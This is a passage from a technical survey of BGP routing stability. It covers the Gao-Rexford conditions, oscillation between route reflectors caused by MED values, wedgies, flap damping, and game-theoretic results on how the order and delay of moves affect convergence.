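Gao and Rexford prove convergence by finding the stable assignment directly. First, the networks act in order from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top, and each takes its best customer route if it has one. Then the networks without a customer route act from top to bottom, and each takes its best peer or provider route. No network can then switch to a route it prefers, and every fair schedule eventually fixes the networks' routes in a similar order. The argument still holds if networks or links are removed.

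In the three-network example, one network breaking one rule is enough to lose this guarantee. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks, 1 is a customer of 2, and 3 is a customer of both 1 and 2. Networks 1 and 2 then follow the rule of preferring customer routes, but network 3 breaks it by preferring its provider route 3-2-0 to its customer route 3-0, and the networks oscillate forever. If 2 were instead a customer of 3, every network would prefer a customer route, but the provider relationships would form a cycle.

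Gao and Rexford also allow networks to rank peer routes equally with customer routes, if the hierarchy still has no cycles when each group of networks linked by peering is treated as a single network. Suppose networks 1 and 3 are peers, and network 2 is a customer of 1 and a provider of 3. Grouping 1 with 3 creates a cycle. Gao and Rexford give a case of this kind that oscillates because 3 chooses a shorter peer route over its customer route.

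### Rankings by neighbour, and filtering

In *Some Foundational Problems in Interdomain Routing*, Feamster, Balakrishnan and Rexford argue that the conditions, which Rexford helped devise, may not always hold in practice. Guaranteeing that the whole internet satisfies the hierarchy condition is difficult, and a network may have legitimate reasons to break the other rules, such as a special agreement to carry traffic between two of its peers.

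For example, in 2001 the provider PSINet ended its peering with another network, AboveNet. To reach PSINet's customers again, AboveNet bought service from Verio, a peer of PSINet, but only for those destinations. Under the export rule, Verio could pass on PSINet's routes only if it treated AboveNet as a customer. The preference rule would then have required Verio to favour AboveNet's routes to other destinations too, though the sale did not cover them.

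Feamster and colleagues asked what would guarantee convergence if networks could filter as they pleased and choose their rankings independently. A natural candidate is the next-hop ranking, in which a network ranks routes only by the neighbour they go through. Business relationships are with neighbours, so this is a common practice. If nobody filters, a stable assignment always exists under next-hop rankings, but BGP may not reach it. Suppose that:

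- 1 prefers to go through 3, then direct, then through 2
- 2 prefers to go through 1, then direct, then through 3
- 3 prefers to go through 2, then direct, then through 1

One stable assignment is 1-0, 2-1-0 and 3-2-1-0. Networks 2 and 3 route through their favourite neighbours, and 1 cannot route through 3 because 3's route already passes through 1. But the networks can also cycle. If 1 and 2 start on their direct routes and 3 starts on 3-2-0, the six switches below return all three to their starting routes.

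| Switch | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 moves to 2-1-0 | 1 is going direct, and 2 likes 1 best |
| 1 moves to 1-3-2-0 | 3 is still announcing 3-2-0 |
| 3 moves to 3-2-1-0 | 3 learns of 2's new route |
| 2 returns to 2-0 | 1's route now passes through 2 |
| 1 returns to 1-0 | 3's route now passes through 1 |
| 3 returns to 3-2-0 | 3 learns that 2 is going direct again |

This cycle depends on outdated announcements. When 1 takes 1-3-2-0, network 3 hasn't yet updated its route to reflect that 2 has left 2-0. If each network filters out indirect routes instead of passing them on, the networks can oscillate even when announcements are up to date, because the only paths left are those of the three-network example, which has no stable assignment.

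Feamster and colleagues also considered a compromise between next-hop rankings and shortest paths. Each network scores a route by adding the cost of its first link to α times the cost of the rest, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that is the same for every network. Setting α = 1 gives shortest-path routing, and α = 0 gives next-hop ranking. Suppose α = 0.5, each direct link to the destination has cost 1, and each link around the ring has cost 0.4. The route through the next network then scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, the direct route scores 1, and the long way round scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1. Lower scores are better, so each network ranks its routes as in the three-network example, and no assignment is stable. Similar costs exist for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

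Their main theorem covers any rule that checks each network's ranking separately, treats all networks alike, and does not change what it permits for existing routes when new networks join. If such a rule allows a network to prefer one path over another that is at least two links shorter, some combination of allowed rankings and filters oscillates. The proof makes three copies of the network with that preference, renames the networks on its paths, and arranges the copies so that each one's longer path ends in the next one's shorter path, which creates a dispute ring. If the preferred path is only one link longer, the theorem guarantees a dispute wheel but not necessarily oscillation. With unrestricted filtering, a rule of this kind can therefore guarantee stability essentially only by requiring networks to prefer shorter paths. The Gao-Rexford conditions avoid this conclusion because they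 restrict filtering and assume a hierarchy that no single network can verify.

### How closely networks follow the conditions

A few networks let outsiders query their routers, which gives some direct evidence about real rankings. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2003 study by Wang and Gao. It compared the local preferences revealed by ten networks with the order customer, then peer, then provider. On average, 83 per cent of the routes fitted this order, with a range from 39 to 99 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent in 2003. Customer and provider routes fitted in about nine cases out of ten, but peer routes in only 59 per cent. Kastanakis and colleagues think the growth of peering may be responsible. Peer links made up 19 per cent of the known links between networks in 2003 and 69 per cent in 2023.

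These figures overstate the threat to convergence. Swisscom gave peers and providers the same preference, so none of its peer routes fitted the customer, peer, provider order, but the Gao-Rexford conditions allow this. Comcast treated customers and peers alike, which is also safe if the hierarchy has no cycles after grouping peers. The ten networks are also a small, non-random sample. In public registries, where networks describe their intended policies, 26 of 32 followed the order for all their neighbours, although their routers may behave differently.

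Luckie, Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer departure in *R&E Routing Policy*. Internet2, the main research and education network in the United States, passes routes from one foreign research network to another, although it treats both as peers. This deliberately breaks the export rule so that the networks can form a global system for scientific data. In May and June 2025, Luckie and colleagues also tested how about 2,600 networks connected to this system chose between research and commercial routes. For 8 to 9 per cent of about 12,000 address blocks, the choice changed with path length, which implies that the networks preferred both kinds of route equally. Ties of this kind between providers are consistent with the Gao-Rexford conditions. Luckie and colleagues also cite a 2015 study in which 14 to 35 per cent of observed routing decisions departed from a model based on these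 conditions and path length.

Networks may face more pressure to depart from the conditions as interconnection grows. The internet was still largely a hierarchy in 2001, but it is now a dense mesh with many more possible paths to each destination. Shao and Gao point out in *Policy-rich interdomain routing with local coordination* that the conditions leave many of these paths unused.

### Whether networks gain by breaking the protocol

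A guarantee of convergence assumes that every network follows the protocol, but a network can gain by announcing a route it does not have. An example from Levin and colleagues has no dispute wheel and satisfies the Gao-Rexford conditions. Network 1 prefers 1-2-0 to 1-0, network 2 prefers 2-3-0 to 2-0, and network 3 prefers 3-1-0 to 3-1-2-0. Network 3 has no link to the destination, 0, so the route 2-3-0 doesn't exist. If every network announces only routes it has, network 2 uses 2-0, network 1 uses 1-2-0, and network 3 gets its second choice, 3-1-2-0.

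But suppose 3 keeps advertising to 2 that it has a direct route to 0. Network 2 then sends its traffic to 3, so 1 loses 1-2-0 and falls back on 1-0. This gives 3 its most preferred route, 3-1-0. Network 2's traffic still arrives, but it travels through 3 and 1 instead of along the advertised path, 2-3-0.

The gain disappears if networks can verify their neighbours' announcements, for example with cryptographic signatures. The proof also covers networks that hide routes or act as if they had different preferences. It compares the routes under honest play with those under manipulation, using the same alternating walk that rules out two stable assignments. If the manipulator gained, the walk would produce a dispute wheel. Because the result also holds for all the networks acting together, the stable assignment is Pareto optimal, meaning no other set of routes would be better for one network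 without being worse for another.

The total value that networks get from their routes can still be far below the maximum. Even under the Gao-Rexford conditions, no procedure can guarantee n networks a total within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε > 0, unless they exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with n. A simple procedure guarantees a total within a factor of n of the best. It finds the network that places the highest value on any route, gives it that route, and fits the other networks' routes around it.

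## Route oscillation in operating networks

The dispute wheels described so far are theoretical, except for the one that Varadhan and colleagues reproduced in a laboratory. In 2002, Griffin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether conflicting policies had caused any of the instability seen in BGP. By then, operators had already run into a different kind of persistent oscillation, between routers inside a single network. There is good evidence for this internal oscillation, but still much less for oscillation between independent networks.

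### Routers that cycle inside one network

A large network has many routers that exchange routes with other networks, and these routers use internal BGP to share the routes they learn with one another. In the simplest arrangement, a full mesh, each router has a session with every other, so they all receive the same routes. The number of sessions grows with the square of the number of routers, so large networks use route reflectors instead. A reflector collects routes from a group of client routers, called its cluster, and sends the other reflectors only the route it selects as best.

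McPherson, Gill and colleagues (2002) showed in *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (RFC 3345) that route reflectors can keep changing routes forever when the network also uses the multi-exit discriminator (MED). Routers compare this hint only between routes from the same neighbouring network.

In the memo's example, a network has two reflectors and three routes to the same block of addresses. The routes tie on every criterion that comes before the MED.

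| Route | From neighbour | MED | Cluster | Internal cost from reflector 1 | Internal cost from reflector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | P | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Y | Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | Q | 0 | 2 | 13 | 12 |

For reflector 1, Y beats X on cost, X beats Z on cost, and Z beats Y on MED, so its preferences go round in a circle. Its choice between X and Y depends on whether it can see Z. If it can, Z eliminates Y, and X then beats Z. The reflectors cycle as follows:

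| Step | Reflector | Routes it has | Choice | Message to the other reflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | X, Y | Y, which is cheaper | announces Y |
| 2 | 2 | Z, Y | Z, which has the lower MED | announces Z |
| 3 | 1 | X, Y, Z | X, because Z eliminates Y and costs more than X | announces X in place of Y |
| 4 | 2 | Z, X | X, which is cheaper | withdraws Z |

After step 4, reflector 1 has only X and Y again, and the cycle restarts. Reflector 2 withdraws Z because it announces only its best route, which is now the one it got from reflector 1. The game has the same structure as matching pennies. In each of the four combinations of choices, one reflector has a reason to switch, so no stable state exists, even though the routes from outside never change. In a full mesh, every router would receive Z, and Y would be permanently eliminated.

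The simplest remedy is to give links between clusters a higher cost than links within them. If the link between the two reflectors cost 100 instead of 1, reflector 2's total cost for route X would be 105. Reflector 2 would therefore keep Z, reflector 1 would always see all three routes, and neither would change its choice. This doesn't work for every network, because the memo also describes one with more than one layer of grouping where three routers cycle even though links between groups already cost far more than links within them. Ignoring MEDs would prevent both kinds of oscillation, but a network may not be free to do that. Comparing MEDs across all neighbours would also prevent both, but neighbours choose these numbers in different ways, so the comparison would mean little.

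*Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation* (Walton, Retana and colleagues, 2016, published as RFC 7964) proposes changing the protocol instead. Reflectors announce several routes for the same block, using a BGP extension called ADD-PATH. They can announce either every available route, which gives the same information as a full mesh, or only the best route from each neighbouring network. In the example, reflector 2 would go on announcing Z while using X, so reflector 1 would keep receiving Z and the cycle would stop. More generally, if links within clusters have much lower routing metrics than links between them, the routes a reflector announces to other reflectors no longer depend on the routes it receives from them. The extra routes take up memory and affect how quickly the network converges, so the paper recommends considering a change of configuration first, and announcing extra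 routes only for the blocks that oscillate.

Operators ran into route oscillation before they could fully explain it. A draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, cites an October 2000 notice in which the router maker Cisco described an "Endless BGP Convergence Problem". In *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, a March 2002 thread on a mailing list for North American operators, Ning (2002) reported a routing table that changed about 1,000 times a minute. Ning suspected this kind of oscillation but could not identify the pattern in the router's logs. McPherson (2002), replying in the same thread, knew of "more than a few" cases and expected others to find more if they looked. Walton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that MEDs played a part in virtually every known persistent oscillation of internal BGP, apart from a couple of artificial examples.

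Basu, Ong and colleagues proved that deciding whether a configuration with route reflection can converge is NP-complete, so checking a network for oscillation in advance is hard in general. They also designed a modified protocol that always converges to the same routes, regardless of message order.

### Wedgies

Routing can also settle in a state that nobody intended. Griffin and Huston (2005), in *BGP Wedgies*, call such states wedgies. In their main example, network 1 buys service from two providers, 4 as its primary and 2 as its backup. Network 2 is itself a customer of 3, and 3 and 4 are peers. Network 1 attaches a tag to the routes it announces to 2, asking 2 to use the direct link only if it has no other route. The system has two stable states:

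| Network | Intended route to 1 | Route after a failure and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2-3-4-1 | 2-1 |
| 3 | 3-4-1 | 3-2-1 |
| 4 | 4-1 | 4-1 |

Suppose the link between 1 and 4 fails. Network 2 correctly falls back on 2-1 and announces it to 3, which passes it on to 4. When the link returns, 4 goes back to 4-1 and announces it to 3. But 3 prefers routes through its customer, 2, to routes through its peer, 4, so it keeps 3-2-1 and never announces 3-4-1 to 2. Traffic from 2 and 3 continues to use the backup link.

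This is another instance of DISAGREE, since network 2 prefers to go through network 3 and 3 prefers to go through 2. The tag creates the conflict by making 2 rank a provider's route above a customer's, which violates the Gao-Rexford preference condition. Network 1 must shut down its working session with 2 until 3 and 2 have switched to the primary route to restore the intended state.

Other wedgies are harder to undo. If network 1 has two backup providers, resetting the session with the one carrying the traffic only moves the traffic to the other, so network 1 must reset both at the same time. In another example, network 1 splits its addresses between two links, each the backup for the other. After a failure elsewhere, resetting a single session does not help. Network 1 must withdraw all its backup announcements and run without a backup for a length of time it can't predict.

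Finding the cause requires knowing the policies of distant networks, so there may be no single operator who can do it. Griffin and Huston also note that an attacker who can briefly interrupt a session could leave a network in an unwanted state that lasts long after the interruption ends.

### Testing for several stable states

Failing and restoring a link moves the example from one stable state to the other. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations*, prove a version of this for any system in the stable paths model with several stable states. Their proof uses the exit of a dispute wheel, which is the last network on the wheel that traffic passes through before leaving it. They show that, for at least one exit, the system moves to a different stable state if every link by which that exit can leave the wheel fails and then returns.

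In the wedgie, networks 2 and 3 form the wheel. In the intended state, network 3 is the exit, and interrupting its link to network 4 sends traffic to the backup. In the unintended state, network 2 is the exit, and the repair Griffin and Huston prescribe is to interrupt its link to network 1.

This suggests a simulator test. After the network settles, the simulator cuts one link, lets the network settle again, restores the link, and compares the final state with the original one. It repeats this for every link, so the number of trials is proportional to the number of links. If any final state differs from the original, the network has at least two stable states. If none does, the network has only one, provided that the exit in question has a single link out of its wheel. If the exit has several, the test can miss a second stable state, because those links may all have to fail together and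 the test cuts only one at a time.

The test also assumes that the network settles after each cut, which can be false. For example, BAD BACKUP turns into BAD GADGET when one link fails.

Yang and colleagues argue that exits usually have only one such link, because designers give networks a clear hierarchy. Their evidence is the topologies they examined, not a count of real networks. They also built a rudimentary prototype on Batfish, an existing simulator of router configurations. The test needs the configuration of every network involved, so it is better suited to an organisation that runs all of them than to the internet as a whole.

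### A mistaken tag in a cloud provider's network

*Astragalus* (2026), by Gu, Feng and colleagues, describes a policy oscillation that engineers traced to its cause. It happened in a large cloud provider's production network, which had roughly 10,000 devices. The provider runs BGP between parts of this network and treats each part as a separate autonomous system.

Switches S3 and S4 received a route from a neighbouring part of the network, gave it a low preference, and announced it to S5, a switch in a third part. S5 sent back only routes with a particular tag, so it would not normally have returned this one. Then engineers added two switches, S1 and S2, whose configuration mistakenly attached that tag.

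S5 now offered S4 the route it had learned from S3. S4 preferred this to its own low-preference direct route, so it switched and withdrew the direct route from S5. S3 likewise switched to the route through S4 and withdrew its own direct route. But once S4 had withdrawn its route, S3 went back to its direct one, and the routes kept flapping. S3 and S4 each preferred to go through the other, much as in DISAGREE, where the networks can oscillate if they keep moving at the same time.

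Astragalus is a repair tool that tries small changes to a configuration and checks each one in a simulator. In a little over five minutes, it found two changes that stopped the flapping and restored the intended routes. One made S4 reject routes from S5's part of the network, and the other raised S3's preference for its direct route. Neither removed the mistaken tag, and Gu and colleagues warn against treating such a repair as permanent.

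In 2002, Griffin and colleagues had no case like this, where a known policy conflict caused a real oscillation. But one company owned all the switches, and the conflict came from a configuration error. The engineers could also read every configuration, which operators of independent networks cannot do.

### How often policies cause oscillation

It is unknown how often routing policies cause oscillation among independent networks. Operators' reports since 2000 mostly concern internal BGP, and they show that oscillation happens but not how common it is. Griffin and Wilfong (2002) state in *Analysis of the MED Oscillation Problem in BGP* that the use of MEDs in practice has led to persistent oscillation, but this statement doesn't give a frequency either.

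It is difficult to measure from outside how often policy conflicts make routes oscillate. Public monitors record route changes but not the private rankings behind them, and a faulty link, a congested link or a router that keeps resetting can also make a route flap. In *Origin Disturbances in BGP*, Pei, Aiello and colleagues analysed a year of data from RouteViews, a public archive of BGP announcements. They found that a small fraction of address blocks accounted for a very large fraction of all changes of origin, the network that announces a block as its own. These blocks switched back and forth between two networks. The pattern looks like a cycle, but either a policy conflict or an unreliable connection could have produced it. The absence of well-documented cases between independent networks is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

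### Why flap damping does not end a policy oscillation

Flap damping is a general defence against routes that keep changing. A router adds to a penalty score each time a neighbour's route changes. When the score passes a threshold, the router ignores the route until the score decays to a lower level. In *BGP Route Flap Damping*, Villamizar (1998) gives the goals of damping as reducing the load on routers and preventing sustained oscillation, without delaying convergence for well-behaved routes.

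Damping can slow a policy oscillation, but it doesn't change the networks' route rankings. In the three-network example, 1 prefers to go through 3, 3 through 2, and 2 through 1. If damping makes network 3 ignore the flapping route from 2, network 3 stays on 3-0, so 1 keeps 1-3-0 and 2 stays on 2-0. The routes stop changing, and the penalty decays until 3 accepts 2-0 again and moves to 3-2-0. Network 1 then loses its route, and the cycle restarts. The networks change routes less often, but they still have no stable assignment to reach.

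Damping can also harm routes that are not oscillating. After a single withdrawal, routers may try a series of alternative paths before they settle, and to a neighbour this looks like flapping. Damping can then delay convergence by up to an hour.

Damping does not help with the MED oscillation either, as McPherson told Ning. Operators apply it to routes from other networks, and in this oscillation those routes are steady while the routers inside the network keep changing their choices.

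### What oscillation costs in lost packets

Route changes matter to users mainly because packets can be lost while routers are updating. *Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1998) reported that high instability can cause packet loss and delay, and that in extreme cases it had cut connections within national networks. *How Stable is Stable in Interdomain Routing* (Cittadini, Di Battista and Rimondini, 2008) says that continuous changes can severely affect service availability.

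In *The Effects of iBGP Convergence*, Schmid, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measured the loss from single route changes in a laboratory network of real routers, modelled on an 11-site American research backbone. They withdrew the preferred route to 10,000 address blocks while a backup route remained available elsewhere in the network, and sent test packets throughout. The median interruption was 1.3 seconds in a full mesh and 2.3 to 2.8 seconds with route reflectors, because the reflectors first offered each other a route that no longer worked.

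The number of blocks had a much larger effect. The median interruption was 45 milliseconds when the withdrawal affected one block and 216 seconds when it affected a million. Other changes were less disruptive. When the preferred route became worse but still worked, the median interruption was zero in a full mesh, 38 milliseconds with one reflector and 53 milliseconds with two.

These figures describe one step of a cycle, and in a persistent oscillation the interruptions would recur. A block interrupted for 45 milliseconds every second, for instance, would be unreachable 4.5 per cent of the time. Some steps may cause no interruption. A network that moves to a better route while its old one still works may lose no packets, whereas one that has lost its route may drop packets until it adopts another.

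Stability and delivery are separate questions. A stable assignment may leave some networks without any route, and packets may get through while routes are still changing. Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong (2013), in *Routing regardless of Network Stability*, ask when every packet can arrive even if the routes never settle. Each round of their model has three stages:

1. Every network updates its choice once, in some order.
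2. Packets move along the chosen links for at least n hops, where n is the number of networks, unless they arrive sooner.
3. Every network learns where its traffic really goes, which corrects any outdated information.

Networks use next-hop rankings, and each also has a list of networks that its traffic must not pass through. The results depend on these lists:

- If the lists are empty, so that networks don't even object to traffic coming back to them, some sequence of update orders delivers every packet within three rounds. This works even if no stable state exists.
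- If each network's list contains only itself, some sequence delivers every packet within n/2 rounds and produces a stable state within n rounds.
- If each list may contain any one network, there is no such guarantee. Even when a stable state exists, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest number of packets that can arrive, for any ε > 0.

The three-network example belongs to the last group because network 1 refuses routes through 2, 2 refuses routes through 3, and 3 refuses routes through 1. Packets can still get through, since none of the six states in its cycle contains a loop. The packet that Varadhan and colleagues imagined circling forever moves only one hop for every two route changes, whereas packets in this model have time to reach the destination between rounds.

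The guarantees for the first two groups assume a well-chosen update order, and no one chooses the order in which networks on the internet update. But if each round's order is random and independent of the others, a suitable sequence will eventually come up, so every packet arrives with probability 1. Laekhanukit and colleagues leave open how long this would take. BGP also lacks the model's third stage, in which networks learn their true routes. And real packets have a hop limit, so a packet that circles for too long is lost even if a later route change would have delivered it.

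## How the order and delay of moves decide whether play settles

DISAGREE settles if its two networks take turns, and it oscillates forever if they always move together. A claim that a system settles therefore has to specify which schedules it covers. Three claims are common:

- Play settles under every fair schedule. In routing, this is safety.
- From every starting point, there is some schedule under which play settles. If players move one at a time, this is weak acyclicity.
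- Play settles with probability 1 when the order of moves is random.

The table applies these claims to four of the gadgets, assuming that the networks can see one another's current routes.

| System | Every fair schedule | Some schedule | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD GADGET | yes | yes | yes |
| DISAGREE | no | yes | yes |
| NAUGHTY GADGET | no | yes | yes |
| BAD GADGET | no | no | no |

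Suppose that in each round each network acts with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If both networks in DISAGREE start on their direct routes, they settle as soon as exactly one of them acts, which has probability 1/2 in each round. The chance that they have not settled after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. NAUGHTY GADGET also settles eventually under random timing, though Griffin and colleagues note that it can oscillate for any length of time first.

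### One network, two orders

Play can also cycle when networks move one at a time. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives an example with three networks. It uses the rankings from the three-network example by Feamster and colleagues that is safe when no routes are withheld. Network 1, for instance, ranks 1-3-2-0 first, then 1-0, then 1-3-0. Each network's strategy is the neighbour it forwards to, and every network can see the others' strategies.

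| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 1 forwards to 3 | 1-3-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 3 goes direct | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 2 forwards to 1 | 1-3-0 | 2-1-3-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 goes direct | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 3 forwards to 2 | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-1-0 |
| 2 goes direct | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |

A temporary failure of the link between 2 and 0 can start the cycle. If the networks then move repeatedly in the order 1, 3, 2, they cycle forever, even though this schedule is fair. If they instead move in the order 1, 2, 3 from the same start, network 1 forwards to 3, network 2 keeps its route, network 3 switches to its direct route, and then network 1 does the same. All three are then on their direct routes, which is the only equilibrium.

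In three of the six states, two networks would prefer to switch routes, and one of the two switches leads straight to the equilibrium. If each network is equally likely to go first, they complete a full lap with probability 1/8. The chance of ten laps in a row is about one in a billion.

The networks can cycle in this game but not under BGP because they see different routes. In the game, network 3's route becomes 3-2-0 as soon as network 2 goes direct, and network 1 can use that route before network 3 has reconsidered. Under BGP, network 3 chooses a route before it announces anything, and because it prefers 3-0, it never offers 3-2-0 to network 1.

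*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from outside routing, a game of three players with two actions each. Moving repeatedly in the order 1, 2, 3 keeps play circling through four profiles, while play in a random order must eventually reach the equilibrium.

### Why random order works in weakly acyclic games

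In a weakly acyclic game, random play from any profile has at least a fixed positive chance p of reaching an equilibrium within a fixed number of moves, so it eventually reaches one with probability 1. Suppose there are n players, best responses are unique, each player is equally likely to move next, and best responses can lead from any profile to an equilibrium in at most L moves. The chance that the next L draws follow such a path is at least 1/n^L, so p can be set to 1/n^L.

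If the game is not weakly acyclic, some profile has no path to an equilibrium, so no order of moves can make play settle from there. This is why the last two columns of the first table agree.

The argument for random order gives only a loose upper bound on how long settling takes. With ten players and a path of ten moves, the bound on the average time is 100 billion moves. Actual play may be much faster, as in the routing example.

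According to *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), weakly acyclic games are also the largest class in which randomised better responses are certain to reach an equilibrium when players can all move at once but sometimes stay put.

Fabrikant and colleagues show that a game is weakly acyclic, even under best responses, if every smaller game formed by removing some of the players' strategies has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium. In routing, removing strategies corresponds to link failures, and the three networks above meet the condition. If the smaller games may have several equilibria, the guarantee fails for some games with three or more players, and play in those games can get trapped in a cycle.

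### Two stable states rule out a guarantee

Extra stable states can also keep the full game from settling. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for a broad class of rules, any system with two or more stable states has at least one fair schedule under which it never settles.

In their model, each player has a finite set of actions and a rule for choosing the next one. At each step, the schedule picks any set of players, who move simultaneously, and everyone sees the result. The theorem applies if every player's rule meets two conditions:

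- Bounded recall: the rule looks back only a fixed number of steps.
- Self-independence: the rule ignores the player's own past and present actions.

Best-response play meets both conditions if best responses are unique. Conversely, any rule that depends only on the other players' current actions is a best response in the game that gives a player a payoff of 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise.

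The proof is a valency argument, a technique from distributed computing. It is easiest to follow for rules that use only the other players' current actions. Suppose that play always settled. A state is committed if every fair schedule from it leads to the same stable state, and uncommitted if the outcome depends on the schedule.

1. If two committed states differ only in player i's action, they lead to the same stable state. Let i move first. Its rule ignores its own action, so it makes the same choice in both cases, and the two states become identical.
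2. At least one state is uncommitted. Take two stable states and turn one into the other by changing one player's action at a time. If every state along the way were committed, they would all lead to the same stable state, by step 1. But each of the two stable states leads only to itself.
3. From an uncommitted state, play can continue until any chosen player i has moved and still be uncommitted. Suppose instead that i's next move always produced a committed state, whenever it came and whoever moved with it. Adding a player to the set that moves changes only that player's action, so by step 1 all the sets that include i lead to the same stable state, b. Now suppose the others move without i. The resulting state differs only in i's action from one that is committed to b. If i moves next, the two become identical, so i's move still leads to b. The same holds however long i waits. Every fair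 schedule lets i move eventually, so they all lead to b, and the original state was committed after all.
4. Apply step 3 to each player in turn, over and over. Everyone keeps moving, so the schedule is fair, but play never reaches a committed state. Stable states are committed, so play never settles.

DISAGREE has two uncommitted states, one where both networks go direct and one where both try to go through each other. If both networks move at every step, play alternates between these states.

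Both conditions on the rules, self-independence and bounded recall, are necessary. A single player that always repeats its current action violates self-independence. Every action is then a stable state, and play never moves. To see why bounded recall is necessary, suppose player 2 copies player 1, and player 1 plays α until it has seen player 2 switch from α to β, after which it always plays β. Play settles under every fair schedule, although both (α, α) and (β, β) are stable. Player 1 only needs to remember whether it has seen that switch, but the switch may be arbitrarily far in the past, so its recall is unbounded.

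The theorem also depends on simultaneous moves. The coordination game has two stable states, but it settles after at most one switch if the players take turns. The theorem's converse is false, because NAUGHTY GADGET has only one stable state and can still oscillate.

The theorem also applies outside routing. Suppose everyone in a social network uses whichever of two technologies most of their friends use, with ties going to the first. It is stable for everyone to use the first technology, and also for everyone to use the second, so by the theorem adoption can oscillate forever in any connected network of two or more people. The simplest case is two friends who start with different technologies and keep switching at the same moment.

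Fischer, Lynch and Paterson introduced valency arguments in 1985, when they proved that computers exchanging messages cannot be sure of reaching agreement if even one of them may crash. The other computers cannot tell whether a silent one has crashed or is just slow. In the model of Jaggard and colleagues, no player crashes, and the oscillation arises because the players' rules are simple. With a more elaborate protocol, one designated player could wait to hear from everyone, choose a state and announce it, but the internet has no such player.

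### Two stable routings

*Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* (Sami, Schapira and Zohar, 2009) had already proved the routing case, that BGP can oscillate forever under some fair schedule if a system has two stable assignments. Griffin and colleagues had shown that two stable assignments imply a dispute wheel, but a wheel alone doesn't imply oscillation, as BAD BACKUP shows.

In the model, a network can either choose the best route it knows of or tell one neighbour which route it is using. A state is coloured red if every fair schedule from it leads to one stable assignment, blue if every fair schedule leads to another, and purple if the outcome is not yet determined. The state before the destination has announced itself is purple, because either stable tree can form outwards from the destination, depending on the order of messages.

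From any purple state, the networks can carry out every possible action at least once and end in a purple state. This is possible because two consecutive actions lead to the same state in either order, with one of them repeated if necessary, so one order cannot lead to red while the other leads to blue. Since there are finitely many purple states, repeating this process eventually returns play to one it has already visited, which gives a fair cycle.

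An oscillation can therefore begin when a destination first appears, without any failure or unusual starting state. Every wedgie has two stable states, so it can also oscillate. A safe set of routing policies can have only one stable assignment. The more general theorem extends this to two proposed successors of BGP that let networks use several routes at once.

### Acting on old information

In the model of Jaggard and colleagues, everyone sees each move immediately. *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, by Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues, drops this assumption. It extends the Simple Path Vector Protocol, which allows arbitrary message delays, to any game. Players announce changes of strategy instead of path, and respond to the latest strategies they know of.

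In this model, DISAGREE can keep oscillating even when timing is random. Suppose both networks announce their direct routes before hearing from each other, so that one message is in transit each way. Each network takes the indirect route if it last heard that the other was direct, and the direct route otherwise. Because networks announce only changes, each message reports the opposite of the sender's previous one, so its recipient switches routes and sends a message in return. Two messages therefore remain in transit forever, whatever the delays. The oscillation can stop if a network reads two waiting messages before choosing, or if it announces its current route only from time to time and so skips some changes.

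Engelberg and colleagues found that if best responses are unique, and there are either only two players or only two strategies per player, play settles under every fair schedule exactly when the game is dominance-solvable. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves each player with only one strategy. They count a strategy as dominated if it is never a best response.

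Play always settles in a dominance-solvable game. Once every player has moved and all earlier messages have arrived, no player is using a dominated strategy or has a record of another player using one. Strategies that become dominated once those are gone then disappear in the same way, until only one profile is left.

The converse is harder, and the following example shows how the proof works when each player has two strategies. Three players each choose 0 or 1:

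- Player 1 prefers 0 only if player 2 is on 0 and player 3 is on 1.
- Player 2 prefers 0 only if players 1 and 3 are both on 0.
- Player 3 prefers 0 only if player 1 is on 1 and player 2 is on 0.

The only equilibrium is for everyone to play 1. If players move one at a time and see the current choices, they always reach it, because the state graph has no cycles. But each strategy is sometimes a best response, so the game is not dominance-solvable, and delays can therefore keep play from ever settling.

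| Step | What the mover believes | Its choice | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | player 1: the others are on 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | player 2: 1 is on 1, 3 is on 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | player 3: the others are on 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | player 1: 2 is on 0 (old), 3 is on 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | player 2: 1 is on 0, 3 is on 0 (old) | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 | player 3: 1 is on 1 (old), 2 is on 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

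Each player then tells the others its current choice, and the cycle starts again. The players reach the equilibrium at step 3, but player 1 leaves the equilibrium because it has heard about player 3's move and not about player 2's.

The general proof uses the same idea. If there are several equilibria, the two-stable-states theorem provides an oscillation. If there is only one, the players take turns until they reach it, and the first player to make its final switch stops listening at that point. Every other player still has a switch to come, so each uses both strategies afterwards. Well-timed messages can therefore make the first player believe any combination of the others' choices, including one that makes it switch back. The other players follow in turn. The players share this information by choosing between acting and telling, as in the model of Sami and colleagues, and Engelberg and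 colleagues show that the oscillation carries over to the model with delayed messages.

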